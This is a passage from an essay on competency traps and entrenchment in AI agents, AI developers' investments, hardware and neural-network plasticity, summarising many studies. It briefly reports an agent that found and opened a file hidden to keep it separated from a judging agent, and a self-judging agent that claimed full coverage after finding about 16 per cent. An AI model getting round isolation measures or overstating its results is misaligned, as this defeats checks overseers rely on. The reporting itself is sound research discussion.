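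In another test, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had GPT-4, GPT-5 and a smaller model pass arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, which answered correctly 60 and 50 per cent of the time. Over 30 runs of 50 rounds each, the models tended to settle on one helper within the first few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs they chose the worse one.

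The mistake did little harm in this test, since a model that always used the worse helper would lose only five correct answers in 50, on average. The helpers were also hard to tell apart. After 25 questions each, the worse one would still have the better record about one time in five. But a model that stops testing after a few rounds will keep making the same mistake however long the work lasts, as in the hot stove effect. Because the helpers' abilities were fixed, the mistake came from a false belief that the model never corrected, not from a lack of practice.

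In larger experiments, Choi and colleagues found that asking models to balance exploration and exploitation often worked worse than choosing helpers at random. An explicit algorithm that favoured less-tested helpers improved results substantially. A developer can add such an algorithm without retraining the model.

Older tests suggest why instructions help so little. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models 50 turns to choose among ten options. The two larger models tried only 6.5 options on average and had nearly stopped trying new ones after ten turns. They were greedy, meaning that they kept choosing whatever had given the highest rewards so far. In 87 per cent of cases, the largest model correctly worked out which option a good exploration rule recommended. Even then, it chose that option only 21 per cent of the time and the best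 one it had already tried 58 per cent of the time.

Training could change this. When Schmied and colleagues added a reward for trying new options during reinforcement learning, the share of options the model tried rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Reinforcement learning can therefore widen or narrow a model's search, depending on what it rewards. Simply making the largest model try every option once worked even better, bringing it close to the performance of the standard algorithm. Randomness alone is a poor substitute for these methods. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that more random sampling made models' choices look different but did not change their underlying strategy.

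### Notes and skill libraries

Many agents store notes or reusable procedures from earlier tasks. The procedures an agent uses most get the most corrections and advice, so they may come to work better than a procedure that has more potential but that nobody has written up.

*S³Gym* (2026) tests how well models learn from such records in seven text games. A model plays 30 practice games, mostly under easier conditions, and takes a harder test after every three. It never sees the official score, so it has to judge its own moves. In one version it can reread the full record of its games, and in another it keeps a summary of strategies to repeat and mistakes to avoid.

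Neither kind of memory was better overall. GPT-5.5's average score in the chess game was 0.02 with the full record and 0.53 with summaries, but in a game based on *Plants vs. Zombies* it scored 44.0 with the full record and 33.5 with summaries. Summaries can omit important details and preserve mistakes. In the chess game, the models incorrectly inferred that they had earned points on more than a third of their moves.

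Training a model on its own experience can do more lasting damage. Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 23 in the *Plants vs. Zombies* game. After training on its practice games, it scored 6, and its score stayed there at all 19 later checkpoints. In a game about trust, the same training raised its score from zero to as much as 30.

The fall from 23 to 6 looks like a competency trap in one respect, because the model had a better way of playing and stopped using it. But the worse way did not score higher in the test. Training had overwritten the better way, which the developer could recover from the earlier checkpoint. The fall also differs from loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn anything new.

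Stored experience can steer an agent towards an action even when that action produced poor results. Schmied and colleagues filled prompts with many repetitions of one action. The smallest Gemma 2 model chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, regardless of its reward. The largest did so only 14 per cent of the time, so larger models may largely avoid this problem.

Agents can also do worse with notes than without them. *Knowledge Activation* cites a study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which files of instructions about a software project reduced the share of tasks agents completed and raised their costs by more than 20 per cent. In another study it cites, however, such files cut running time by 28 per cent. *S³Gym* cites research in which one defective skill in a library corrupted an agent's later work.

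*Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) shows that inherited notes can be useful but hard to check. In its experiment, two agents compiled a list of Nvidia's desktop graphics cards, one estimating how many there were while the other collected them. Over six runs, agents using Anthropic's Opus model stored 54 lessons. With these notes, agents using the weaker Sonnet model covered an average of 98.6 per cent of the estimated total, up from 93.1 per cent without them, and the cost fell from $9.40 to $5.13.

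Three runs that started with the notes arrived at the same total, 266. Xie suggests the notes made the estimates more accurate, but the runs may also have agreed because they started with the same notes. Under different conditions, the agents' lists of candidates ranged from 265 to 411 products. If 266 was too low, every run inherited the same error, and the coverage figures made the results look more complete than they were.

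Xie's system has several safeguards. The notes are only advice, and new observations never replace old ones, so a later agent can see how the advice has changed. The agent that decides whether the list is complete cannot see the methods of the agent that collects the items. In Xie's earlier work, a single agent that judged its own results reported full coverage after finding 15.9 per cent of the items. Xie first tried to keep the two roles apart by hiding files, but one agent found a hidden file and opened it, so Xie gave the agents separate workspaces.

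*Knowledge Activation* adds automatic checks to reject work that breaks an organization's rules, but an adequate old procedure would pass them. Running some tasks without the library might do more to prevent traps, since Akke and colleagues found that removing the record widened the search.

None of these studies shows a strict trap, because none gave agents a superior procedure that needed practice and then measured whether the library kept them from learning it. Researchers could easily design such an experiment by stocking a library with an adequate procedure, offering a better one that takes practice, and measuring whether agents use the better one often enough to master it.

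### Research agents with one number to improve

In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy launched autoresearch, a system that lets AI agents run their own experiments on graphics processors to improve a single measure. This measure is usually a model's test loss, or how badly the model predicts text it has not seen in training.

Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that agents will do well at narrow targets of this kind and find many local improvements, but he doubts this will lead to new approaches. A model with a lower test loss is not always more useful to people, and he thinks the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together. He recalls similar excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about software that searched automatically for better model designs, but says this software, called AutoML, never changed how he worked.

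This is a forecast based on experience, and today's agents can do far more than the AutoML software of those years. A run that produces only small adjustments is weak evidence of a competency trap, because small adjustments may be all there is to find in a system that people have already tuned. To test whether an agent is missing a better design, researchers would need a task for which they already knew of one and the agent did not.

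An agent that keeps only the changes that help in short trials could still fall into a competency trap, because it would reject changes that help only after longer training. For example, it would discard a design that makes the loss 2 per cent worse at first but 5 per cent better after ten times as much training. The developer could let the agent pick a few promising changes that failed the short trials and test them for longer.

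## Sunk investment and entrenched design

Even if the longer tests turn up a better design, the developer may keep the old one, having already bought chips, written software and collected data for it. People call this sunk investment, but the term may refer to any of three reasons. The developer may be factoring in money it cannot get back. It may have worked out, correctly, that switching would cost more than it saves. Or so many parts of its system may depend on an early choice that nobody can change it without rebuilding the rest. Engineers call this last case entrenchment.

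### When keeping the old system makes sense

The sunk cost fallacy is treating money already spent as a reason to continue. A firm that spent 50,000 on its old system will not recover the money by using the system for longer, so the amount should not affect its decision. AI agents may also commit the fallacy, since language models have recommended continuing failing projects when told of past spending. But it is easier to correct in an agent than in a manager. A developer can leave past spending out of what the agent reads, or ask for the same decision with and without the figure to see whether the answer changes.

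Keeping an old system can be the right decision. Suppose the old system costs 10 per unit of output to run, while a new one would cost 7 per unit plus 3,000 to set up. The new system saves 3 on each unit, so switching pays only if the firm still has more than 1,000 units to produce. The firm is right to compare the running cost of the old system with the full cost of the new one. An outsider may mistake this for the sunk cost fallacy, because in both cases the firm keeps using equipment that nobody would buy today.

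More generally, switching pays if n(c₀ − c₁) > F − S, where n is the number of units still to produce, c₀ and c₁ are the running costs per unit of the old and new systems, F is the cost of setting up the new system, and S is the resale value of the old equipment. If the firm could sell its old equipment for 600, it would need to produce only 800 more units to justify switching. An entrant owns neither system, so if both would cost it 3,000 to set up, it will choose the new one no matter how little it plans to produce. Entrants can therefore adopt a better method before an incumbent does, even if the incumbent has made no mistake.

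The early losses in a competency trap act as part of F. An organization that changes its method has to pay for new equipment and accept poor results while it practises, so heavy investment makes a trap harder to leave.

A fixed set-up cost delays a change but rarely prevents it for good. If set-up costs 3,000 and the old system costs 10 per unit to run, a firm needs to produce 1,000 more units to justify switching to a system that costs 7 per unit, but only 500 if the new running cost falls to 4. A firm that skips one improvement may well take the next. For the old system to survive indefinitely while alternatives keep improving, the cost of switching has to rise too. Entrenchment could raise it, because every part that comes to depend on an early choice adds to the work of changing that choice.

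### Hanson and Lemire on ageing software

Robin Hanson, who made a version of the argument from firms, thinks this kind of entrenchment is nearly universal. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he hypothesizes that systems which adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He sees the pattern in brains, species, cells and product designs as well as in software. In another post on the blog he adds firms, empires and legal systems, and expects that even emulated minds (software copies of human brains) would eventually need replacing. He thinks visions of a superintelligence that improves itself indefinitely "have not sufficiently considered system rot".

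His list is probably too broad. It includes the innovator's dilemma, but Seagate held back its 3.5-inch drive because of its customers, not because its designs had become too rigid to change.

Software fits the hypothesis better. *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, Scalable Path's summary of a 2025 podcast interview with Hanson, explains that each new feature adds parts that depend on one another. Later changes therefore take more work, until patching the program takes more work than rewriting it. Hanson distinguishes this from technical debt, the extra work created by earlier shortcuts. Programmers can remove technical debt, but he thinks rot builds up even when they write clean code.

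A program's size alone might cause trouble. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, while a hundred can form 4,950, so a program with ten times as many parts has 110 times as many places where one part might interfere with another. Programmers avoid most of this potential interference by dividing a program into modules. If the hundred parts form ten modules of ten, and the modules interact only through fixed interfaces, there are 450 pairs inside the modules and 45 between them, for a total of 495, a tenth of the original number. However, an interface becomes hard to change, because every module that uses it has to change as well.

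The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disputed Hanson's claim in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015). He argued that if modification made software rigid, every start-up would have to write its own database and web server. His main example was Linux. Linus Torvalds wrote its kernel, the core of the operating system, for personal computers with Intel's 386 chip. It later ran much of the internet and became the basis for Android phones, and by 2015 more than 14,000 programmers had contributed over 20 million lines of code. Apache, then the most important web server software, had been patched so often that its name is a pun on "patchy". Lemire was also still using a Java programming interface from 1998 or earlier, which he thought had become more flexible with each update.

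Lemire gives much of the credit to modules. When a phone makes no sound, a programmer can usually trace the fault to a sound driver of a few thousand lines and ignore the millions of other lines. Testing and records of every change also help. He concludes that an AI system could keep learning almost forever, and that older systems would usually be better than younger ones.

Hanson answers by distinguishing content from architecture. Content is whatever people can add or change without changing the rest of the system, and architecture is everything else, though he accepts that the difference is one of degree. He thinks Lemire's examples grew large and old because they never had to change their core architecture. When a new approach needs a different architecture, programmers mostly have to start again. Lemire says young programmers often start from scratch because writing code is more fun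 than reading it, but Hanson replies that new systems replace old ones far too often for that to be the only reason.

This distinction resolves much of the disagreement. Linux can accept thousands of new drivers, which are content, and still resist changes to how its central parts fit together. But Hanson's answer could become circular if people decide what counts as architecture after seeing how a system turned out. They could then say of any system that adapted well that its architecture never needed to change, and no example could count against him. A fair test would have to label the parts of a program in advance, then record how much work it takes to change each one as the program ages.

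Lemire proposed his own test of Hanson's claim, which implies that software programmers modify heavily should age faster than software they rarely touch. Lemire believes the opposite happens, but he also says that the best projects attract the most updates, so heavily modified software may be flexible because programmers prefer to work on flexible software. Linux and Apache are also survivors, and projects that became too rigid to maintain are harder to remember. Ben Babcock, commenting on Lemire's post, wondered how much of the original Linux or Apache code was still in use. If programmers have replaced nearly all of it, including the interfaces, then what Hanson calls architecture can change gradually, but if only the interfaces remain, the evidence favours Hanson.

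AI agents make a better experiment possible. Researchers could take two copies of a program and have agents make a thousand unrelated changes to one and ten to the other. Fresh agents would then make the same new changes to both copies, and researchers would compare how much work the changes took. Some changes should affect only one module and others an interface between modules. The agents would be equally skilled each time, which no study of human programmers over twenty years could ensure.

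Generalist species are the one clear exception Hanson allows to his rule. They appear to stay adaptable over very long periods, even though each animal ages, while specialist species seem to die out more easily. He suspects that this adaptability has required large evolutionary sacrifices. So even on his account, a lineage can avoid decay when its individual members do not. An AI developer that replaces each model with a successor resembles a lineage more than a single animal, so what it passes on from one model to the next matters more than how well any one model ages.

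### What an AI developer would have to redo

A developer that changed its basic design would have to train a new model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses data from the research group Epoch AI to chart the record cost of a training run over time. By July 2026 the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of training GPT-4 in 2023. The estimates are uncertain and cover only some models.

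The final training run is the smaller part of the cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6 per cent of it on the final training of models it released. The estimated share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. MiniMax's share would be about 12 per cent without one family of models whose cost is especially uncertain. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that were never released.

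Some of what a developer learns from these experiments, such as the best training settings and the rate at which a model improves with size, holds only for the design it tested. If a third of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on everything except final runs went to such knowledge, changing the design would mean repeating $1.5 billion of experiments, three times what the final runs cost. A developer's largest sunk investment may therefore be its knowledge of how to train one kind of model, which is similar to the practice that causes a competency trap.

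But the same figures suggest that AI developers are less attached to old methods than most firms. They already use most of their research computing to find out what works, and a small trial of a new design costs far less than a final run. Competitors can also learn from the leader's experiments without paying for them. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle it.

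Data and tests can also entrench a design. A tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens a model reads, is part of the architecture in Hanson's sense. A model's weights work only with the tokens it learned with, so changing the tokenizer usually means further training or starting from scratch. It also makes average error per token harder to compare between models, because that measure depends on how long the tokens are. Adding documents to the training data, by contrast, changes only the content.

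A developer may also have chosen its training documents by checking which ones helped small models of the current type. A different type of model might learn more from the documents the developer rejected, but the comparison would be between models trained on data that suits the current type. The developer can store the rejected documents cheaply, but it would have to train more models to find out which of them would help.

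### The hardware lottery

Chips take longer to change than data or software, and Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that they have often determined which ideas succeed in AI. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, including backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights. But neural networks depend on multiplying large matrices, and the general-purpose processors of the time did this badly because they handled instructions one after another. Attempts to build special chips failed for lack of customers. Graphics processors (GPUs), which manufacturers had developed for video games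 and films, solved the problem because they could do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker feared that chips designed for neural networks would create a new lottery, in which an idea's success depended on how well it suited the hardware. Her example was the capsule network, an image recognition model meant to cope better with rotated objects. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips (TPUs), which favour matrix multiplication. A new generation of chips typically cost $30–80 million, took two to three years to develop, and made commercial sense only if the intended use would last more than three years. Hooker wrote that researchers who could not influence the hardware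 came to treat it as "a sunk cost to work around".

These delays could matter more if AI speeds up research. A chip designer who starts today has to guess which calculations will be useful in three to six years. The faster model designs change, the safer it is to bet on an operation that nearly all of them share, which is now matrix multiplication. Rapid progress in algorithms could therefore make hardware more conservative.

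Later work has applied Hooker's idea to the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for transformers could lead developers to neglect text diffusion, a different way of generating text that might prove better in the long run. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a loop much like the one Levitt and March found in organizations. A design that runs efficiently on existing chips attracts money, better tools and larger experiments, which make it look even stronger. But the paper also points out that the existence of this loop is not proof that the alternatives were better.

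There is some evidence that the transformer would have done well even without its hardware advantage. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) compares it with graph neural networks, which process data as points joined by links. A transformer is mathematically a graph network in which every token is linked to every other. Its dense calculations suit modern chips, so the paper calls it the current winner of the hardware lottery. But with enough training, transformers can also learn patterns that designers have to build into other graph networks, such as the tendency of nearby items to affect one another. The transformer's success therefore reflects both speed and ability, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

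Chips and models have since adapted to each other. *LENS* (2026) explains that two steps in a transformer, layer normalization and softmax, cannot run directly as matrix multiplication, so chip designers have to add special circuits for them or fit them onto existing ones. The paper proposes replacing both steps, which would adapt the model to the chip. Other researchers are designing chips to suit the model. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) describes a proposal to run attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones, on analog in-memory hardware, which computes with continuous electrical signals. In 2020 Hooker listed this kind of hardware among the risky directions that lacked an immediate market. Compared with GPUs, it could cut energy use by a factor of up to 10,000 and delay by a factor of up to 100. If it succeeds, it will free transformers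 from the limits of GPUs and make it harder for any other design to catch up.

Developers depend less on any one chip maker than on the transformer. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, so it can move work between suppliers. But this flexibility doesn't make it easier to adopt a design that suits none of these chips.

Research agents could inherit the bias without anyone intending it. A new design might need 20 per cent fewer calculations than a transformer but use the chip only a fifth as efficiently. Each trial would then take four times as long, and an agent that compares results after an hour of training would reject the design. The developer could have the agent record the number of calculations as well as the time. If a design needs fewer calculations but takes longer, the hardware is slowing it down, and the developer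 could find out what a suitable chip would cost. Few of the human researchers who tried capsule networks had that option.

### Whether AI makes it cheap to start over

Hanson's main reason for doubting complete rewrites is that the old system keeps changing while programmers build its replacement. Suppose a program has 1,000 features and gains 10 more every month. A team that can rebuild 12 a month catches up by only 2 a month, so it needs 500 months to finish. If AI agents let the team rebuild 60 a month, it needs only 20. This fivefold increase in speed would make the project 25 times shorter, and many rewrites that used to be hopeless would become practical.

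This assumes that nobody uses the same agents on the old system. If agents also raise its growth from 10 features a month to 50, the rewrite will take 100 months. To finish sooner, the company would have to limit additions to the old system for a while, which its customers might resist. Alternatively, programmers can replace one module at a time while the system keeps running, a method called the strangler pattern. Hanson accepts that this works but thinks it only postpones a complete rebuild, since very few systems last 40 or 50 years without one.

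On Hanson's account, changes wear a system out, not the passage of time, so an intelligence explosion could bring on the decay in much less than forty years. Agents that modified a program a hundred times as fast as people do would make forty years of changes in about five months. AI could also speed up the repair, so the outcome depends on whether it speeds up the decay or the repair more.

OpenAI's figures for October 2026 suggest that agents are still better at some parts of the repair than others. They did far worse at writing the code that runs finished models than at monitoring training runs. That code has to fit particular chips and models, so a change of design would affect it more than most other code. But the agents' overall success rate has been rising quickly, and a person can correct a failed attempt or have an agent try again, so the figures are a poor guide to how expensive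 such rewrites will be in a year.

A rewrite is in one way easier than new work, because the old program supplies the right answers. Agents can run both versions on the same inputs and fix whatever differs. With formal verification, they can go further and write a computer-checked proof that a program meets a precise specification. Both methods make it much safer to replace old code. But a replacement that has to match the old program's behaviour will keep its interfaces and possibly its mistakes. To change the architecture, someone must decide what the new system should do differently, and the old program's answers are no guide to that. Easier rewriting therefore does more to reduce technical debt than to reduce the entrenchment that worries Hanson.

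Cheaper code also leads people to write more of it. Hanson expects lower costs to make a great many new uses of software worthwhile. Each new program will depend on existing ones, so the total cost of changing a shared interface could rise even as the cost per line falls.

### Why computing stays expensive

Labour is only part of the cost of a new system. Suppose that half of the 3,000 in the first example pays for software and half for hardware and training. If agents cut the software cost by 90 per cent, the total falls to 1,650 and the firm needs 550 more units, instead of 1,000, to justify switching. If the software were free, the firm would still need 500.

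Real proportions are similar. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that hardware accounted for 47–67 per cent of the cost of developing leading AI models, research staff for 29–49 per cent and energy for the rest. Free labour would have cut the cost by at most about half.

The formula that Denain and Wu used to estimate the cost of training shows what agents can and cannot change:

cost = X/(3600 · P · u) × h

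X is the number of calculations in the run, P is the peak number a chip can do per second, u is the fraction of that peak achieved in practice, and h is the hourly price of one chip. By this formula, a run of 10²⁶ calculations on chips that can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ per second, at 25 per cent of the peak and $2 an hour, would take about 112 million chip-hours and cost about $225 million. The formula does not include the cost of writing the training program.

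Better programs can still lower the cost. If agents improve the code so that the chips reach 35 per cent of their peak, the cost falls to about $160 million. These savings are limited because u cannot exceed 1. A better algorithm reduces X, and such improvements have no obvious limit. Cheap programming alone will not make it cheaper to start over, but agents can do so by finding methods that need less computing.

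Falling chip prices make it cheaper to repeat last year's largest training run with a new design. But the new design has to compete with this year's models, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that total spending keeps rising because use grows faster than prices fall.

Buildings and chips create the strongest rational case for keeping what already works. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion up front but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Once it is built, its owner has good reason to prefer methods that run well on it, even if a newcomer would do better with a method that needs different chips. Being able to rent out spare capacity weakens this reason, as a higher resale value does in the first example. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rents some of its data centres to Anthropic and Google.

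A developer that rents its computing can be just as committed. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, as Sean reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Most of this money has not yet been paid, but switching methods would not cancel the bill, so the cost is already sunk when the company compares designs. Its total purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion in November, with about half due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn noted in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). If demand weakened, the company would be under pressure to use its capacity for whatever customers would pay for immediately,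 and a slow new line of research would be hard to defend.

For now, rapid growth keeps past purchases from mattering much. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If a developer's spending triples every year, its spending in all earlier years combined is only half of what it spends in the current one. It can switch to different chips mainly by changing its next order, unless it has already signed contracts for future purchases. If spending levelled off, after five years the developer would have four times as much invested in old equipment as it spent in the current year. Entrenched hardware is therefore unlikely to end a period of fast AI progress by itself, but it could prolong a slowdown that began for another reason.

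## Resetting a system to recover its ability to learn

As mentioned earlier, a neural network can lose plasticity after long training, so that it learns new tasks worse than a fresh network would. This can happen even when the developer keeps the same chips and basic design. An obvious remedy is to reset all or part of the network. How much of a competency trap this would remove depends on where the old habits are stored.

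### Networks that stop learning

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment. It turned ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks by pairing its 1,000 classes at random. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. It kept most of its weights from one task to the next. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, which is about as well as a linear network, one with no hidden layers, does.

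In another of their tests, a larger network learned to recognize five kinds of image, then ten, and so on up to 100, with all the earlier images still in its training set. At each stage, the researchers also trained a new network from scratch on the same images. The continuing network did better at first because its earlier learning helped, so an early reset would have lost this advantage. After 40 kinds of image it began to lose ground, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than the new network's.

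A network can lose plasticity even if its task never changes. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk on a floor with constant friction. It improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt.

Many units inside these networks had become almost inactive or too similar to one another. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, restarts the least useful units a few at a time. It scores each unit by a running average of |h| · Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the w's are its outgoing weights to the next layer. It then gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the restarted unit does not disturb what the network already does. In the 100-class test, the algorithm restarted about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

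A restarted unit has a score of zero, so it would normally be the next one restarted. The algorithm prevents this by exempting new units for a fixed number of updates. An unfamiliar method in a competency trap has no such protection. With continual backpropagation, the networks kept learning in all of these tests, although the robot's network also needed a small penalty on large weights.

Loss of plasticity makes a competency trap harder to leave, although it is not itself a trap, because the network has not come to prefer an inferior method. In the earlier example, the new method made up its early losses on the twelfth use. If the system learned half as fast, this would take until the twenty-second use.

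Ash and Adams had already seen part of the problem in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019). Networks that continued from earlier training when more data arrived did worse on new examples than networks that started fresh, even though both fitted their training data about equally well. Some settings closed the gap, but apparently only by giving up the time that continuing was meant to save.

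In reinforcement learning, agents can rely too heavily on what they learned first. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that periodic resets improved results across a wide range of tasks. Where the bias was not a problem, performance dropped after each reset but recovered within a few thousand steps. Such agents usually learn from a stored record of past experience, which a developer can keep when resetting the network.

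### Whether language models lose plasticity

These networks are tiny compared with language models, so Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) ran a similar test on text in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, using models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of each of eight languages in turn, then repeated the cycle. After every round, the researchers taught Vietnamese to a copy of the model, then discarded the copy. At first, the larger models learned Vietnamese more easily after each round, but every model eventually began to learn it less well.

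The decline began after roughly T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269 blocks of training, where P is the number of parameters and each block is 5 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by only about 77 per cent. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on a mix of all eight languages, but the effect was small enough that differences between languages often hid it.

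The prediction fits an earlier result. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the researchers took versions of the open model OLMo-1B from different points in its training and taught each to follow instructions. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens then scored up to 3 per cent worse on a test of instruction following than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been the better model beforehand. The researchers saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

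Springer and colleagues traced the problem to models becoming more sensitive as they train, so that a change of a given size does more damage to what they know. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes this to developers shrinking the training steps towards the end of a run. An abrupt change of task can also do damage. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found less damage in OLMo-1B when training moved gradually to the new goal or kept mixing in some of the old data. Nobody has yet found a single cause that explains every case, as *AltNet* (2025) and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues both acknowledge.

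It is unclear whether today's leading models, which are far larger, lose plasticity in ordinary training. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the formula gives about 81 trillion tokens, but the largest model used to derive it was about 300 times smaller. Dohare and colleagues note that developers normally freeze a model's weights before release. When developers have a lot of new data, they usually reset by discarding the old network and training a new one on all the data, old and new. An AI system that kept updating its own weights for years would lose this protection.

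### Four kinds of reset

A developer can reset an AI system at several levels:

| Reset | What the developer loses | What it has to pay for | What the reset removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing an agent's context | The agent's record of its current task | Rereading files and repeating some work | The pull of recent results on the next choice |
| Deleting stored notes | Lessons from earlier tasks, both right and wrong | Slower or less accurate work until agents write new notes | The advantage of procedures that earlier agents wrote up and corrected |
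| Returning to an earlier checkpoint | All training since then | Repeating the useful part of that training | Narrowing and loss of plasticity since the checkpoint |
| Training from scratch | Everything in the weights | A full training run | Habits stored only in the weights |

Clearing the context takes almost no effort, and it can work without destroying information. In the laboratory-planning experiments described earlier, the prompt no longer included past results, but a statistical tool could still use them. An agent with no record at all may repeat experiments that have already failed.

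Deleting notes can be expensive if the notes are good. In Xie's experiment with lists of graphics cards, notes cut the cost of the work almost in half. A developer could keep the notes and run one task in twenty without them to find out whether the notes are holding agents back. At the costs in Xie's experiment, this would raise the average cost by about 4 per cent. The developer can also archive the notes and restore them later.

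A model can also be returned only part of the way to a checkpoint. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 passes, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. They also moved the 32-pass version part of the way back. They averaged its weights with those of the original model, then reset the small set of units most responsible for its overconfident answers to their original values. The table shows average scores on eight tests.

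| Version | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then a partial reset | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The partial reset cut the model's score almost in half, but after further training this version was the best of the three. Its lead over the version with two passes was only half a point, and the gap was even smaller in a second experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model that used software tools. The researchers chose thirty-two passes, an extreme amount of training, to make the problem visible. The result supports partial resets as a repair for overtraining, but a developer that stops training in time gains little from them.

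A still smaller reset can sometimes help. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained language models on about 100 million tokens of medical research text. The models then learned mathematics, programming and general question answering more slowly, but did not slow down on further medical text. Much of the slowdown came from the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. Training corrections reach the rest of the network through this layer, and it had begun to weaken the ones needed for other subjects. Restoring the layer to its original values recovered part of the lost speed. The researchers did not try to preserve what the models had learned in the meantime, so this is not yet a practical repair.

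A model can also forget less than it seems to have forgotten. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, taught models a series of classification tasks and then retrained only the output layer. If the earlier training had included reminders of old tasks, this closed 96–99 per cent of the performance gap between these models and models that had learned all the tasks together. Without reminders, it closed about three quarters of the gap. A developer whose model seems to have lost old skills should therefore try retraining the output layer before going back to a checkpoint.

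A reset can also mean updating the reference point used in training. In reinforcement learning, developers often penalize a model for drifting too far from a fixed reference copy. A weak penalty doesn't prevent the narrowing described earlier, while a strong one limits how much the model can improve. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that periodically replacing the reference copy with the latest version of the model can avoid both problems, provided each stage of training is accurate enough.

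Training from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the largest models, so the developer needs to know when it is worthwhile. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, fitted a formula to more than 450 training runs:

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

L is the model's final error, D₁ is the number of tokens in its first round of training and D₂ the number in its second. The other letters are positive constants. A longer first round gives the model a better start but makes each token in the second round less useful. Liew and Kato doubled a half-billion-parameter model by copying its layers and then trained it further. At first it did better than a new model of the same size, but with enough training the new model overtook it, even though the comparison didn't count the training the original model had already received. These models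 were small, and the constants would differ for large ones, but a developer could fit the same formula to its own runs.

### What happens to the competency trap

A reset that removes practice makes it easier to compare methods fairly. In the aircraft example, if a factory had no practice in either method, the new one's advantage would be visible on the first unit. But the reset also erases the skill built up with the old method, which the system would need again if the new one proved disappointing.

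Some better methods perform worse at first even when nobody has practised the alternative. A reset does not help a system find these methods, because it removes what the system has learned from its choices without changing how it chooses. After a reset, a system that drops whatever begins badly would again drop the late bloomers in the earlier laboratory example.

Nor do they change who pays for the system, so an AI developer's subscribers would have the same preferences after a reset as before.

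### Emulated minds and firms

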